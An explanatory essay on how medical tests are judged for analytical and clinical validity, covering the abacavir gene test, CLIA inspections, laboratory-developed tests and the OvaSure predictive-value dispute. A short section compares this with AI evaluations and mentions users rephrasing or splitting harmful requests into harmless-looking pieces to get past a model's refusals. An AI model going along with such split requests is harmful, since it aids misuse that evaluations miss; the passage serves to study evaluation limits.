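# Analytical validity and clinical validity in the oversight of laboratory tests and AI evaluations

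## What it means for a laboratory test to be valid

Analytical validity and clinical validity are two standards for judging a medical test. A test has analytical validity if the laboratory accurately and reliably detects or measures its target in a specimen, such as a gene variant in a blood sample. It has clinical validity if the result accurately identifies or predicts a disease or other health condition. A third standard, clinical utility, is whether using the test improves patients' outcomes after accounting for harms. A test can meet one of these standards and fail another, and American regulators do not check all of them for every test. People who test AI systems for dangerous behavior face a similar problem.

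### A gene test before an HIV drug

Abacavir is an HIV drug that doctors prescribe in combination with others. Doctors diagnose a hypersensitivity reaction in 5 to 8 percent of patients during their first six weeks on the drug. The symptoms are fever, rash, stomach trouble and sometimes respiratory problems, and they generally clear within three days of stopping the drug. A patient who later starts it again can die. *HLA-B\*5701 testing to predict abacavir hypersensitivity* (Ma, Lee and Kuo, 2010) sets out the evidence for a genetic test that doctors can order before the first dose.

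The test detects HLA-B\*57:01, one version of a gene for a cell-surface protein that displays fragments of the cell's own material to the immune system. Abacavir binds in a groove in this version of the protein and changes which fragments it displays, and immune cells can then react as if to something foreign. A clinic collects blood or saliva, and a laboratory checks the DNA for the variant and reports a positive or negative result. The doctor chooses a different drug if the result is positive, but can prescribe abacavir if it is negative and still watches for symptoms.

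Analytical validity requires the laboratory to read the gene correctly. Ma and colleagues cite a comparison of four laboratories in different countries. None reported the variant in a sample that lacked it. Three found it in every sample that had it, and the fourth missed one carrier, for a detection rate of 99.4 percent. *HLA-B\*5701 Screening for Hypersensitivity to Abacavir* (Mallal, Phillips and colleagues, 2008), which reports a large trial of the test, compared two laboratory methods and found complete agreement after excluding two patients with missing results. Agreement does not prove that either method is right, but two different techniques are unlikely to make all the same mistakes. *An Evidence Framework for Genetic Testing* (National Academies, 2017) also includes in analytical validity whether a result stays the same when the operator, the batch of reagents, the instrument or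 the temperature changes.

None of this concerns abacavir yet. A laboratory could establish all of it with samples from healthy blood donors who will never take an HIV drug.

To learn whether the variant predicts the reaction, researchers have to give the drug to people with and without the variant and see who reacts. The trial by Mallal and colleagues did this in its control group, whose members took abacavir and had their blood samples tested only at the end. Of the 842 patients in that group who could be assessed, 48 carried the variant, and 23 of those 48 had a reaction that a skin patch test confirmed. None of the 794 patients without the variant had a confirmed reaction. A negative result is therefore very reassuring, while a positive result means roughly even odds of a reaction.

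Those figures depend on what one accepts as a reaction. The symptoms resemble those of an infection or a reaction to another drug. Doctors diagnosed 66 cases in the control group, 36 of them in patients without the variant. The test therefore misses more than half of the cases if the doctors' diagnoses are the standard, but none if the patch test is, even though the laboratory results are the same. Mallal and colleagues believe that the doctors diagnosed too many reactions. They have decent grounds, since doctors in earlier blinded trials had reported the reaction in 2 to 7 percent of patients who were not taking abacavir. The perfect score against the patch test is probably close to the truth, but Mallal and colleagues concede that a negative patch test cannot rule a reaction out.

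A test can predict a reaction without helping patients, so the trial also compared two ways of treating them. The researchers randomly assigned 1,956 people in 19 countries either to be tested first, with carriers kept off abacavir, or to start treatment without the test. Confirmed reactions occurred in 23 of 842 unscreened patients and none of 802 screened patients. Reactions that doctors diagnosed from symptoms occurred in 7.8 percent of the unscreened group and 3.4 percent of the screened group. The researchers estimated that screening 100 similar patients would prevent about four diagnoses of hypersensitivity but deny the drug to two people who could have tolerated it. This drawback is easy to accept when other HIV drugs are available.

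GlaxoSmithKline, the maker of abacavir, sponsored the trial and employed several of its authors, and Mallal owned a company that was seeking a patent on the testing. Random assignment and blinding protect against much of the bias these interests could introduce, and a separate French study of 137 patients also recorded no reactions among those it screened. Negrini, Nicola and colleagues (2026), in *Human leukocyte antigen pharmacogenetics in infectious diseases*, still treat abacavir as the clearest case for testing a patient's genes before prescribing a drug against infection.

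### How a test can meet one standard and fail the next

Few tests have evidence this good on all three counts. Suppose, for example, that a laboratory advertises a test for a gene variant, V, as a predictor of early hearing loss. Its technicians read V correctly in 999 samples out of 1,000. Researchers then follow 1,000 people with V and 1,000 without it, and by the age of sixty, 100 people in each group have lost much of their hearing. The test has excellent analytical validity because it detects V accurately, but it has no clinical validity because people with V are no more likely to lose their hearing than people without it.

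If instead 600 of the carriers lost their hearing and only 50 of the others did, the test would be a good predictor. It would still have no clinical utility, at least for health outcomes, if no drug or precaution delayed the loss and audiologists fitted the same hearing aids at the same point whether or not they had seen the result. Patients who tested positive would get extra appointments and some years of worry without hearing any better.

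Some people would want to know anyway, perhaps to choose a career or to learn sign language early. Specialists define clinical utility somewhat differently. The National Academies define it by measurable improvement in clinical outcomes and value for managing the patient's care. An expert panel on genetic tests that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) set up in 2004 also counted better personal decisions.

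Laboratory errors, by contrast, undermine every later use of the result. If technicians misread V in a third of their samples, V is still strongly linked to hearing loss, but that link is of little use to a carrier whose report came back negative.

The antibiotic flucloxacillin, which occasionally injures the liver, provides a real case similar to the invented one, and it involves the same variant as the abacavir test. Negrini and colleagues cite a study in which carrying HLA-B\*57:01 raised the odds of that injury about eightyfold, a very large effect for genetics. But the injury occurs in only about one in 10,000 patients. If carriers are as common as they were in the abacavir trial, 10,000 patients on flucloxacillin would include about 560 carriers and one case of liver injury. Keeping every carrier off the drug would mean changing about 560 prescriptions to prevent at most one injury.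 Negrini and colleagues report that routine screening is not recommended.

The laboratory work for the two drugs would be the same, so a test's clinical validity can be judged only for a stated condition that it should predict and a stated group of people who will take it. *ACCE Reviews of Genetic Tests* (Palomaki, McClain and Haddow, 2005) gives an example from cystic fibrosis, an inherited disease that a child can develop when both parents carry a faulty copy of one gene. Laboratories detected the faults they were looking for in about 98 percent of the samples that contained them. But the standard panel of faults would have identified 78 percent of carrier couples among non-Hispanic white Americans and only 42 percent among African Americans. Better laboratory technique would not close that gap, because the panel leaves out many of the faults that African American carriers have.

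### Who checks tests in the United States

The main federal law on medical laboratories is the Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments of 1988, or CLIA. A laboratory needs a CLIA certificate before it can accept human samples for testing, according to the FDA's *Clinical Laboratory Improvement Amendments (CLIA)*, and a government filing lists 308,833 registered laboratories. The Centers for Medicare and Medicaid Services (CMS), the agency that runs the big public health insurance programs, issues the certificates and enforces the rules. Every two years, CMS or an approved body inspects laboratories that do more complicated testing. According to CMS's *CLIA Program & Medicare Lab Services* (2024), the purpose is to ensure "accurate, reliable, and timely patient test results". Inspectors check the quality of the laboratory's work, not whether a correct result predicts disease.

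One tool is proficiency testing. An outside program sends a laboratory samples whose correct results the program knows, the laboratory tests them as it would a patient's, and the program grades the answers. Under CLIA, the program sends a new set three times a year.

*The history and evolution of HLA typing external proficiency testing schemes* (De'Ath, Rees and Pritchard, 2023) reports 13 errors on HLA-B\*57:01 in a British proficiency testing program between 2017 and 2022, an error rate of 0.34 percent. Nine were false negatives, the more dangerous kind here because a doctor who trusted the report would prescribe abacavir. Laboratories did far worse on the genes that help in diagnosing coeliac disease, with between 22 and 46 percent of participants making errors in the years 2020 to 2022. That is a share of laboratories, not of reports, so the two rates are not directly comparable. Many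 of these laboratories did not understand how to name or interpret the combinations of variants they had found. In 2018, two laboratories reported wrong results because they had followed misleading instructions in a commercial kit, instructions that the manufacturer later revised. Proficiency testing is good at exposing such mistakes, but the organizers grade each answer against the known gene type of the sample, so even a perfect score does not show how often people with that type fall ill.

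The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), CMS's counterpart, regulates the tests themselves as medical devices. Its role depends heavily on where a test comes from. Many laboratories buy commercial kits from manufacturers. Pew Charitable Trusts' *What Are In Vitro Diagnostic Tests, and How Are They Regulated?* describes how the FDA usually regulates these kits. The agency sorts them by risk, and manufacturers of most moderate-risk kits and all high-risk ones must go through premarket review, in which the FDA examines the evidence before patients are tested. That evidence must cover both analytical and clinical validity.

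A laboratory-developed test, or LDT, is one that a single laboratory designs, makes and uses itself; the FDA ties the term to a facility with its own CLIA certificate. AACC's *Modernization of CLIA LDTs* (2022), a position statement from an association of laboratory professionals, explains that CMS treats any modification of a kit that the FDA has cleared or approved as a new test, and therefore as an LDT. The FDA has generally not required premarket review for LDTs. CLIA requires the laboratory to demonstrate a test's analytical validity but, as AACC acknowledges, not its clinical validity, which is left to the laboratory.

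The term "laboratory-developed test" (LDT) refers to where a test was made, not how good it is. The Pew Charitable Trusts notes that some LDTs perform as well as reviewed kits or better. Two hospitals could offer the same gene test, one using a kit and the other its own method, and a patient would have no obvious way to tell which was which.

Officials at both agencies have described this split. Shuren and Hughes (2024) wrote in *FDA and CMS Statement* that CLIA is separate from FDA oversight in scope and purpose, and that CMS lacks the expertise to ensure that tests work. They were arguing for an FDA rule on LDTs that a court later threw out, so their account is not neutral. But the laboratories' own association agrees with them on the narrower point that CLIA does not require proof of clinical validity.

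Neither system routinely assesses clinical utility. According to the Pew Charitable Trusts, the FDA does not apply it as a standard, while CMS considers it as an insurer deciding whether to pay for a test. If a laboratory had developed the abacavir test in-house, CLIA would have required the laboratory to show that the test could find the variant. Researchers and a drug company ran the trials that proved the variant mattered to patients.

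### The parallel with AI evaluations

An AI evaluation tests what an AI model can do or tends to do. The evaluators give the model a set of tasks under fixed conditions, score its responses by a rule chosen beforehand, and report the result. They might send a chatbot 500 requests for help in breaking into computer systems and find that it refuses 490. If they tested the right version of the model and scored it accurately, and a second team would get the same result, the evaluation has roughly what is called analytical validity in a blood test. A separate question, much closer to clinical validity, is whether a model with that score will do little harm once millions of people are using it. Some of them will phrase their requests in ways the evaluators never thought of, or split one request into ten harmless-looking pieces. The comparison with blood tests is weaker for some of the harms that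 people fear most from AI, because they are rare or have never happened. Doctors saw abacavir reactions in several patients out of every hundred, within six weeks, so researchers could compare the reactions with the test results. Researchers have far fewer cases with which to check whether an evaluation score predicts these AI harms.

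## What a CLIA inspection checks and where it stops

A laboratory that wants to offer the HLA-B\*57:01 test can buy an FDA-cleared kit or develop its own method. CLIA requires much less work if it uses the kit. The rule is section 493.1253 of Title 42 of the Code of Federal Regulations (eCFR, *Laboratory Requirements*). The laboratory must comply before it reports its first patient result from the test, but tests it used before April 24, 2003 are exempt.

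### Verifying a kit and establishing a new test

A laboratory that uses a manufacturer's kit unchanged has to show that its own staff and equipment can match the accuracy, precision and reportable range the manufacturer has already measured. It must also check that the manufacturer's normal values suit its patients, since a range based on young men may be wrong for a clinic that treats elderly women. The regulation calls these checks verification.

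The value of verification depends on the quality of the manufacturer's figures, which the FDA has not always examined. The regulations treat a kit as "FDA-cleared or approved" even if the FDA exempts its class from premarket review. Jeffrey Shuren, then head of the FDA's device center, told a U.S. House subcommittee in November 2015 that about half of all tests are low-risk and do not go through this review.

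A laboratory that develops its own test has no manufacturer's figures to match, so it must establish the test's performance itself. The list of characteristics it must establish is longer and includes analytical sensitivity, analytical specificity and "any other performance characteristic required for test performance".

A laboratory that modifies a cleared kit has the same duty. CMS's *State Operations Manual Appendix C* (2025), the agency's guidance for inspectors, lists many changes that count as modifications, including a different dilution, a longer incubation, a skipped step, and a new cutoff between positive and negative. Running a blood kit on urine also counts. Using a diagnostic kit for screening counts too, even though the chemistry is identical.

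Suppose a laboratory builds a test for a hormone in blood. Its technicians measure a reference sample containing 100 units per liter 20 times over several days, and their readings average 108. Accuracy is closeness to the true value, and this test reads 8 percent too high. Precision is how closely repeated measurements agree. If all 20 readings lie between 105 and 111, the test is fairly precise, and the technicians can probably correct the error by recalibrating the instrument. Readings scattered from 60 to 150 would be a worse problem, because recalibration does not reduce scatter. CMS expects laboratories to check precision within a run, between runs, between days and, unless the system is fully automated, between operators.

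Analytical sensitivity is the smallest amount of the hormone that the test can distinguish from a blank sample, say 2 units. Analytical specificity is the extent to which the test measures only this hormone. Fat in the sample, burst red blood cells or a drug the patient is taking might raise the reading, and the laboratory has to document such interference. When doctors speak of a test's sensitivity and specificity, they usually mean clinical sensitivity, the share of people with a disease who test positive, and clinical specificity, the share of people without it who test negative. A test that can detect 2 units of the hormone will still miss most cases of a disease that rarely changes the hormone level.

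The reportable range is the span of values for which the laboratory has shown its results are accurate. If the range runs from 5 to 500 and a patient's sample reads 800, the laboratory can report "greater than 500", dilute the sample and measure it again, or send it to another laboratory.

One of these characteristics is the reference interval, or normal range, which is the range of values expected in a defined group. The regulation's example is 95 percent of people presumed to be healthy. The laboratory might measure the hormone in 200 healthy volunteers, without testing anyone who is sick, and find that all but ten have between 40 and 160 units. Because the interval is set to cover 95 percent of healthy people, one in 20 will fall outside it, and a healthy person who takes ten unrelated tests has about a 40 percent chance of at least one abnormal result. The laboratory does not have to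 find out how many people with a given disease would fall outside the interval.

### How much a clean validation proves

The regulation sets no minimum number of samples and no pass mark. Under CMS's guidance, the evidence should show performance "adequate to meet the clients' needs". The laboratory's own director and its clinical consultant, a doctor or similarly qualified person who advises the laboratory's clients, judge whether it does.

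Suppose a laboratory develops its own HLA-B\*57:01 test, tries it on 60 samples from known carriers, and identifies all 60. A test that misses 5 percent of carriers would also do this about one time in 20, since 0.95 to the 60th power is about 0.046. By a statistical shortcut called the rule of three, if *n* samples produce no errors, the true error rate could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95 percent confidence. For 60 samples, that is 5 percent. To bring the limit down to 1 percent, the laboratory would need to test about 300 carriers with no errors.

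If carriers are as common as in the abacavir trial, 10,000 patients would include about 560 of them. With a 5 percent miss rate, the laboratory would report 28 of those carriers as negative, and roughly half of the 28 could expect a reaction if their doctors prescribed the drug. If the laboratory also tested 60 people without the variant and made no errors, its false positive rate could still be 5 percent, which would mean 472 false positives among the other 9,440 patients. Nearly half of its positive reports would then be false.

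These are the highest error rates consistent with the data, and the real ones are probably much lower. Laboratories in the British proficiency testing program made errors on this variant only 0.34 percent of the time. But 60 error-free results alone are too few to establish a rate that low.

The calculation also assumes that the samples are independent and resemble those of real patients. If the technicians had tested 20 carriers three times each, they would have learned a good deal about precision and much less about accuracy, because a test that missed one carrier's DNA would probably miss it again. With only 20 independent carriers, the limit rises to about 14 percent.

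The laboratory must keep checking the test once it is in use. On each day of patient testing, it must generally run a positive and a negative control, or two controls of different concentrations if the test produces a number. For many instruments, it must also recheck the calibration at least every six months. These checks are good at catching a reagent that has gone off or an operator who has become careless, but poor at catching a flaw that was there from the start, such as an inability to read a certain type of sample, unless the control material includes that type.

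### When the inspectors come

The laboratory must finish its validation before it reports results, but it does not have to show CMS the evidence first. Patrick Conway, a senior CMS official, told the same House subcommittee that CLIA focuses on "post-market review, laboratory by laboratory".

Conway also said that CMS inspects a laboratory before giving it a certificate for moderately or highly complex testing. This seems to contradict the point above, but there are two certificates. A new laboratory first receives a registration certificate, which allows it to test patients until inspectors have visited, and the certificate of compliance comes after the visit. An established laboratory that adds a test has even less to wait for, because inspectors will look at the new test on their next regular visit, and only if they select it. A laboratory that introduced a test a month after one visit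 and ran it on 50 patients a week would have tested about 5,000 people before the next visit.

In 2015, CMS had roughly 25 people running CLIA at its central office and a little over 100 inspectors in the states, for about 250,000 registered laboratories. The workload is lighter than that ratio suggests because laboratories that perform only the simplest tests are exempt from most of the requirements, and private accreditors inspect many of the others. The inspectors are mostly medical technologists and former laboratory workers trained in protocols and equipment. Conway said that they look at the director's documentation that the laboratory is following a protocol to detect the right substance; they do not repeat the validation.

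This limits what an inspection can establish even about analytical validity. Lois Capps, a member of the subcommittee, asked whether a cancer patient would get the same result from two hospitals that had each developed a panel of gene tests. Conway conceded that the two panels could give different results and lead doctors to different treatments. Each hospital might have a complete validation file even though nobody had compared the two panels.

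Advance notice was another weakness, at least in the past. *Clinical Lab Quality*, a 2006 report by Congress's auditors at the GAO, found that most inspecting organizations announced their visits, which took place every two years, in advance. It concluded that weaknesses in inspections, complaint handling and enforcement were hiding real and potential quality problems. It also found too little comparable data to judge the quality of testing nationwide. The report is 20 years old, so it is better evidence of how such a system can fail than of how inspectors work today.

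A laboratory can choose inspection by a private accreditor instead of the government. There were seven accreditors in 2015, all nonprofit. CMS approves an accreditor only if its requirements, taken as a whole, are at least as strict as CLIA's, and then sends government inspectors to a sample of accredited laboratories. In a hypothetical example in the regulations, these inspectors visit 200 laboratories and find serious deficiencies in 60, but the accreditor had reported comparable deficiencies in only 22 of those. If the deficiencies in the other 38 were probably there when the accreditor visited, the accreditor's "rate of disparity" is 38 out of 200, or 19 percent.

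### How accurate the results are

At the 2015 hearing, Shuren gave several figures to show that laboratories make serious mistakes with LDTs. He said that as many as 20 percent of LDT results had been wrong for one breast cancer test that guides treatment. A University of Texas medical center got results for 105 cancer patients from one laboratory and then from a second, and according to Shuren, the two disagreed on half of 32 gene variants. He said other reports had found that 27 percent of results were incorrect.

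Error rates like these would be alarming if they were typical, but Shuren was making the case for FDA regulation, described the studies only briefly, and gave no comparison with FDA-reviewed kits. The Texas example may be about clinical validity rather than measurement. According to Shuren, the center concluded that patients' care would differ because companies *interpreted* results differently. Two laboratories can read the same DNA sequence and disagree about whether a variant matters for treatment.

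Recalls are also hard to interpret. Manufacturers recalled FDA-regulated tests more than 300 times in 2014. Shuren argued that manufacturers find faults because the FDA requires them to look, though the number might also suggest that FDA review does little to prevent faults. One laboratory that had put its LDTs through FDA review and adopted the agency's monitoring systems had since made eight recalls. Shuren has a point, since a laboratory that does not monitor its tests after launch will have few recalls whether the tests are good or bad. For the same reason, a lack of known failures among LDTs is weak evidence that they work.

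A fairer comparison would send identical samples of known content to many laboratories, some using kits and some using LDTs, and count the errors. Shuren and Hughes say that problems with LDTs are getting worse. The publications they cite as evidence include a 2022 paper by Pfeifer and colleagues on using reference samples to compare cancer gene tests, but their statement gives no error rates from any of these publications.

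Samples of known content are the best tool available for this purpose. They directly expose false positives and false negatives. Because every laboratory receives the same material, differences in results cannot come from differences between patients. The samples can also reveal a fault in one method that its users would never notice by checking their own work.

For tests that produce a number, however, the "known" value can be the average of the participants' own results. The regulations allow a proficiency testing program to use this average, after removing outliers, when the group has at least ten laboratories. The group can consist of laboratories with similar instruments and reagents, so if every instrument of one model reads 8 percent too high, all of its users can get good grades for wrong results. A program can avoid this by setting the target with an independent reference method,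 if one exists.

Under the regulations, a laboratory's participation in proficiency testing is "unsuccessful" for a given substance only if it fails two rounds in a row or two out of three. CMS's guidance lists proficiency testing standards for specialties including bacteriology, toxicology and blood compatibility, but not for human genetics.

Even a well-designed program tests only part of the process. Its samples arrive correctly labeled and in good condition, but a patient's blood may sit too long in a warm van or be put in a tube with another person's name on it. Manufactured samples may also be easier to analyze than a small piece of tumor preserved in wax. A program can include only a limited number of variants, so a laboratory may do well on the common ones but miss a rare one that no program has ever included. A good score on these samples also doesn't show whether the test can predict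 who will fall ill.

### Where clinical meaning enters

CLIA's requirements partly concern the medical meaning of results, though critics sometimes talk as if they didn't. A laboratory's procedure manual must include, where applicable to the test, "panic" values, the results that signal immediate danger to life. Choosing these values requires knowing what the measured substance does to patients.

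The regulations also give clinical duties to a laboratory's director and clinical consultant. The director of a laboratory that performs highly complex tests, which include all LDTs, must ensure that its methods have the "capability of providing the quality of results required for patient care". The director must also ensure that reports contain the information needed to interpret them and that clients can ask someone what a result means for a particular patient. Under the rules for moderately complex testing, the clinical consultant helps clients order appropriate tests and makes sure that reports support interpretation for the individual patient. Laboratories that perform highly complex tests must also have a clinical consultant.

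One person may serve as director of up to five laboratories and needs to visit each only twice a year, but must remain available by telephone or online.

Clinical evidence can also be part of the validation itself. If a laboratory develops a test for a substance that nobody has measured before, it may have no reference sample or established method to compare the test with. CMS's guidance then allows the laboratory to support the test's accuracy with research showing that its results match patients' clinical condition. CMS also warns that a manufacturer's clinical data do not support "off-label" uses of its kit, such as screening with a test intended for diagnosis. An inspector who follows this guidance has reason to ask why a laboratory has changed a kit's purpose.

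None of these provisions requires anyone to show that a test predicts disease. The invented test from the previous section reads variant V almost perfectly but does not help predict hearing loss. The laboratory could validate its reading of V, describe the supposed link on its reports, have a doctor ready to discuss each result, and might well pass inspection. A conscientious director would refuse to offer the test, and the duty to provide results of the quality "required for patient care" arguably requires that refusal. But the director makes that decision, and Conway testified that CMS's inspectors do not assess clinical validity and are not trained to do so.

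Private accreditors, of which the College of American Pathologists is the best known, can ask for more than CLIA does. AACC draws this contrast and notes that many laboratories that run LDTs subscribe to the major accrediting organizations. An accreditor that required evidence for a laboratory's clinical claims would fill part of the gap. However, the rate of disparity that CMS uses to check accreditors counts only failures to meet CLIA's own conditions, so it could be zero even if the accreditor let every unsupported clinical claim pass.

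CLIA itself could also arguably reach further than CMS takes it. National Law Review's *CMS Seeks Broad Stakeholder Input on CLIA Regulations* (2026) summarizes the statute as requiring a laboratory to have a quality program adequate for the "validity and reliability" of its examinations. "Validity" could easily cover whether a test result means what the laboratory claims. The *CLIA Modernization Proposal* (2015) from the Association for Molecular Pathology (AMP), a professional society, would have amended the law to "clarify" that "examination" and "procedure" include tests a laboratory develops itself. The word "clarify" suggests that AMP thought CLIA already covered these tests. But AMP had to propose a new system of outside reviewers to assess the clinical evidence behind them.

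CMS reads its own role more narrowly. G2 Intelligence's *FDA and CMS Address LDT Regulation Before Energy and Commerce Committee* quotes Conway's written testimony that CLIA regulates "how and by whom the test is conducted and reported out". He said this excluded both the science behind a test and its clinical validity. The statutory phrase partly supports his reading, because it describes a program for controlling the quality of laboratory work, and evidence about who later falls ill comes from medical research. But Conway was supporting the FDA's bid to review those matters and explaining that CMS had no staff for it. His testimony is therefore weaker evidence of what Congress would allow inspectors to do than of what they actually do, for which it is strong evidence.

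CMS partly reopened the subject of clinical validity in July 2026, when it and the CDC asked the public how laboratories establish the performance of tests that the FDA has not cleared or approved. According to National Law Review, one question was which performance characteristics the existing rules and guidance fail to address. The examples included clinical validity and technical matters such as carryover, the contamination of one sample by traces of the last. The agencies asked for comments by September 14, and the request does not change any rule.

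Shuren described a heart test that reached patients in the meantime. A laboratory offered a test of a gene called KIF6 to predict heart disease and patients' response to statins, the common cholesterol drugs, and said it had studies to support the claim. Shuren did not suggest that the laboratory had misread the gene, but better studies later found that the gene was not associated with either. By then more than 150,000 people had taken the test, which the FDA estimated had cost over $2 billion. The laboratory kept selling it for some time afterwards, until demand fell.

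## How an accurate measurement becomes a clinical prediction

The problem with the KIF6 test was the supposed link between the gene and heart disease, which reading the gene more carefully could not have fixed. Researchers judge such a link by counting how often test results agree with patients' health.

Researchers describe a test's clinical validity with four figures. Clinical sensitivity is the share of people with a condition who test positive, and clinical specificity is the share of people without it who test negative. Researchers calculate both from people whose health they already know. A patient, however, knows her result and wants to learn about her health. The useful figures for her are the positive predictive value (PPV), the share of people with a positive result who have the condition, and the negative predictive value (NPV), the share of people with a negative result who do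 not.

The abacavir trial illustrates all four measures. All 23 patients with a confirmed reaction carried the variant, for a clinical sensitivity of 100 percent. Of the 819 patients without a confirmed reaction, 794 tested negative, for a clinical specificity of 97 percent. No patient who tested negative had a confirmed reaction, so the NPV was 100 percent. But only 23 of the 48 patients who tested positive had a confirmed reaction, so the PPV was 48 percent.

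### From the marker to the disease

The analytical terms sound almost the same as the clinical ones. For the hormone test in the previous section, analytical sensitivity meant the smallest amount the laboratory could detect. For tests that report a marker as present or absent, laboratories also use the term for the share of samples containing the marker that the assay (the laboratory procedure) reports as positive. Analytical specificity is then the share of samples without the marker that the assay reports as negative. Both figures describe the samples, not the health of the people who gave them.

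Suppose 60 percent of people with a disease carry a certain marker, and the assay for it never makes a mistake. Of 1,000 people with the disease, 600 test positive. The other 400 correctly test negative for the marker, but they still have the disease. The test's clinical sensitivity is therefore 60 percent, and better laboratory work cannot raise it.

Real assays do make mistakes. Let *m* be the share of patients who carry the marker, *a* the analytical sensitivity and *b* the analytical specificity. A patient can test positive in two ways: she carries the marker and the assay finds it, or she does not carry it and the assay reports it anyway. Adding the two gives

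clinical sensitivity = *m·a* + (1 − *m*)(1 − *b*)

If *m* is 0.6 and both *a* and *b* are 0.99, the result is 0.594 + 0.004, or 59.8 percent. Perfecting the assay would add only 0.2 percentage points, while adding a second marker that half of the missed patients carry would add about 20. The cystic fibrosis panel described earlier had this problem among African Americans.

The second term in the formula counts laboratory errors that happen to give a sick person the right answer. An assay that reported the marker in everybody would be useless, yet its clinical sensitivity would be 100 percent.

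Healthy people can carry the marker too. If their share is *h*, the same reasoning gives

clinical specificity = (1 − *h*)·*b* + *h*(1 − *a*)

If the assay is perfect and *h* is 2 percent, 20 of every 1,000 healthy people get an accurate report that is also a false alarm. The 25 abacavir patients who carried the variant but had no confirmed reaction were in this position, and the laboratory had no error to correct.

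Both formulas assume that the assay performs equally well on samples from sick and healthy people. That may be untrue if, for example, the sick people's samples are small, badly preserved pieces of tumor. Researchers would then need separate values of *a* and *b* for each group.

A test that measures an amount needs a cutoff to separate normal results from abnormal ones. If a hormone is high in sick people, raising the cutoff reduces false alarms but misses more of the sick, so a test's sensitivity means little without its specificity at the same cutoff. Measurement errors matter most near the cutoff. If doctors treat anything above 160 units as abnormal, an instrument that reads 8 percent too high will show a healthy person's level of 150 as 162, and doctors will treat it as abnormal.

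### From the test to the patient

The PPV depends on sensitivity, specificity, and prevalence, which is the share of the people tested who have the condition.

Suppose a test has 99 percent clinical sensitivity and 99 percent clinical specificity, and a laboratory uses it on 100,000 people, of whom one in 1,000 has the condition. The test will be positive for 99 of the 100 people with the condition and for 999 of the 99,900 people without it. Of the 1,098 people who test positive, 99 have the condition, so the positive predictive value (PPV) is about 9 percent.

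In general, let *p* be the prevalence, *s* the clinical sensitivity and *c* the clinical specificity. True positives make up *p·s* of everyone tested, and false positives make up (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*). Therefore

PPV = *p·s* / [*p·s* + (1 − *p*)(1 − *c*)]

NPV = (1 − *p*)·*c* / [(1 − *p*)·*c* + *p*(1 − *s*)]

For a rare condition, the PPV depends far more on specificity than on sensitivity. Raising this test's sensitivity to 100 percent would increase the PPV only from 9.0 to 9.1 percent, while raising its specificity to 99.9 percent would increase it to about 50 percent. The test's NPV of 99.999 percent is only slightly higher than the 99.9 percent chance that an untested person picked at random does not have the condition.

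The test can still be useful with a PPV of 9 percent. A positive result raises the person's chance of having the condition about ninetyfold, and a positive result on a second test with the same performance would raise it to about 91 percent if the two tests' errors were independent. Repeating the first test usually won't achieve this, because a healthy person who carries the marker will tend to test positive again.

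Screening for ovarian cancer requires an especially accurate test because the disease is rare. In *Status of Tumor Markers in Ovarian Cancer Screening*, Bast (2003) uses a prevalence of one in 2,500 among postmenopausal women without symptoms, and says that a test would need a sensitivity above 75 percent and a specificity above 99.6 percent to reach a positive predictive value (PPV) of just 10 percent. By the PPV formula, a test with 75 percent sensitivity would need a slightly higher specificity, 99.73 percent.

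### OvaSure

Doctors still have good reason to want a screening test for ovarian cancer. *FDA Takes Action on Ovarian Cancer Screening Test* (2008), a National Cancer Institute bulletin, reports five-year survival above 90 percent when doctors catch the disease early and 30 percent when it is advanced. They catch it early in about one case in five. The established blood marker, a protein called CA-125, misses many cases.

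Gil Mor, a cancer biologist at Yale, hoped to do better by combining several proteins. "Cancer" (2011), a feature in *Nature* by the journalist Lizzie Buchen, describes the project from its start. A company co-founded by another Yale scientist screened samples from Mor's collection for 169 candidate proteins, comparing newly diagnosed patients with women who had come in for routine gynecological exams. The researchers narrowed the list to four proteins and later added two more, including CA-125.

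Alvero, Azori and colleagues (2008), in *Diagnostic markers for early detection of ovarian cancer*, reported on the six-protein version, using samples from 362 healthy controls and 156 newly diagnosed patients. They developed models on some of the samples and kept the rest, from 181 controls and 43 patients, as a test set. The model they chose classified 221 of those 224 samples correctly. The published sensitivity of 95.3 percent and specificity of 99.4 percent are consistent with correct results for 41 of the 43 patients and 180 of the 181 controls.

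The paper also gave a PPV of 99.3 percent, although two of its authors, the statisticians Ziding Feng and Gary Longton, had calculated 6.5 percent.

Both sides were describing the same test, but they used different shares of women with cancer. Feng and Longton used the prevalence of one in 2,500. Among 250,000 women there would be 100 cancers, of which the test would find 95.3 on average. At a rate of one false positive in 181 controls, the other 249,900 women would have about 1,381 false alarms. Dividing 95.3 by the roughly 1,476 positive results gives 6.5 percent. (Using the rounded specificity of 99.4 percent gives 6.0 percent.) The higher figure used the share of cancers in the study, which Nature gives as 46 percent. The researchers had set that share when they decided how many patients and healthy women to include.

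| Women tested | Share with ovarian cancer | PPV | False alarms per cancer found |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share behind the published PPV | 46% | 99.3% | under 0.01 |
| The study's 224 test samples | 19% | 97.6% | 0.02 |
| Women at high risk | 0.5% | 46% | 1.2 |
| Postmenopausal women generally | 0.04% | 6.5% | 14 |

Mor defended the test by saying he had always intended it for women at high risk. He is partly right. Nature reported a prevalence of around 0.5 percent among women with a family history or a mutation in one of the BRCA genes. If the test performed as published, nearly half of the positive results in this group would be correct, which is far better than 6.5 percent but still far below 99.3 percent. The higher figure applies to a group in which almost half the women have the disease, and no screening program would ever see such a group.

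The published figures are also inconsistent with the NPV of 99.2 percent that Cancer World (2017) reports alongside them. At the published sensitivity and specificity, that NPV requires a prevalence of about 15 percent, so it and the PPV cannot describe the same group of women. An earlier conference talk may explain the mismatch. According to Patient Care Online's *SGO*, Aliza Leiser of the Yale team presented the same two predictive values with a different sensitivity and specificity. Leiser also said that the 99.3 percent PPV applied to the study's own participants and that it would be 12.6 percent in the general population.

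All of these calculations treat the measured specificity as exact, but it is based on one false positive in 181 samples. The true false-positive rate could be as high as 2.6 percent, with 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the PPV among postmenopausal women would be about 1.4 percent.

Feng and Longton had noticed the 99.3 percent in the page proofs and asked Mor to change it. Feng recalls that Mor agreed, while Mor understood that Feng had accepted the higher number. After publication in February 2008, Feng complained to Mor and to the journal, and Mor added the lower value in a footnote and a written correction. By then Yale had announced the test in a release, which Medical Xpress ran as *New test detects early stage ovarian cancer with 99 percent accuracy* (2008). Accuracy here means the share of all samples that the test classifies correctly, which was 221 of 224. This measure is a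 poor guide for a rare disease because, at a prevalence of one in 2,500, a doctor who told every woman she was healthy would be 99.96 percent accurate.

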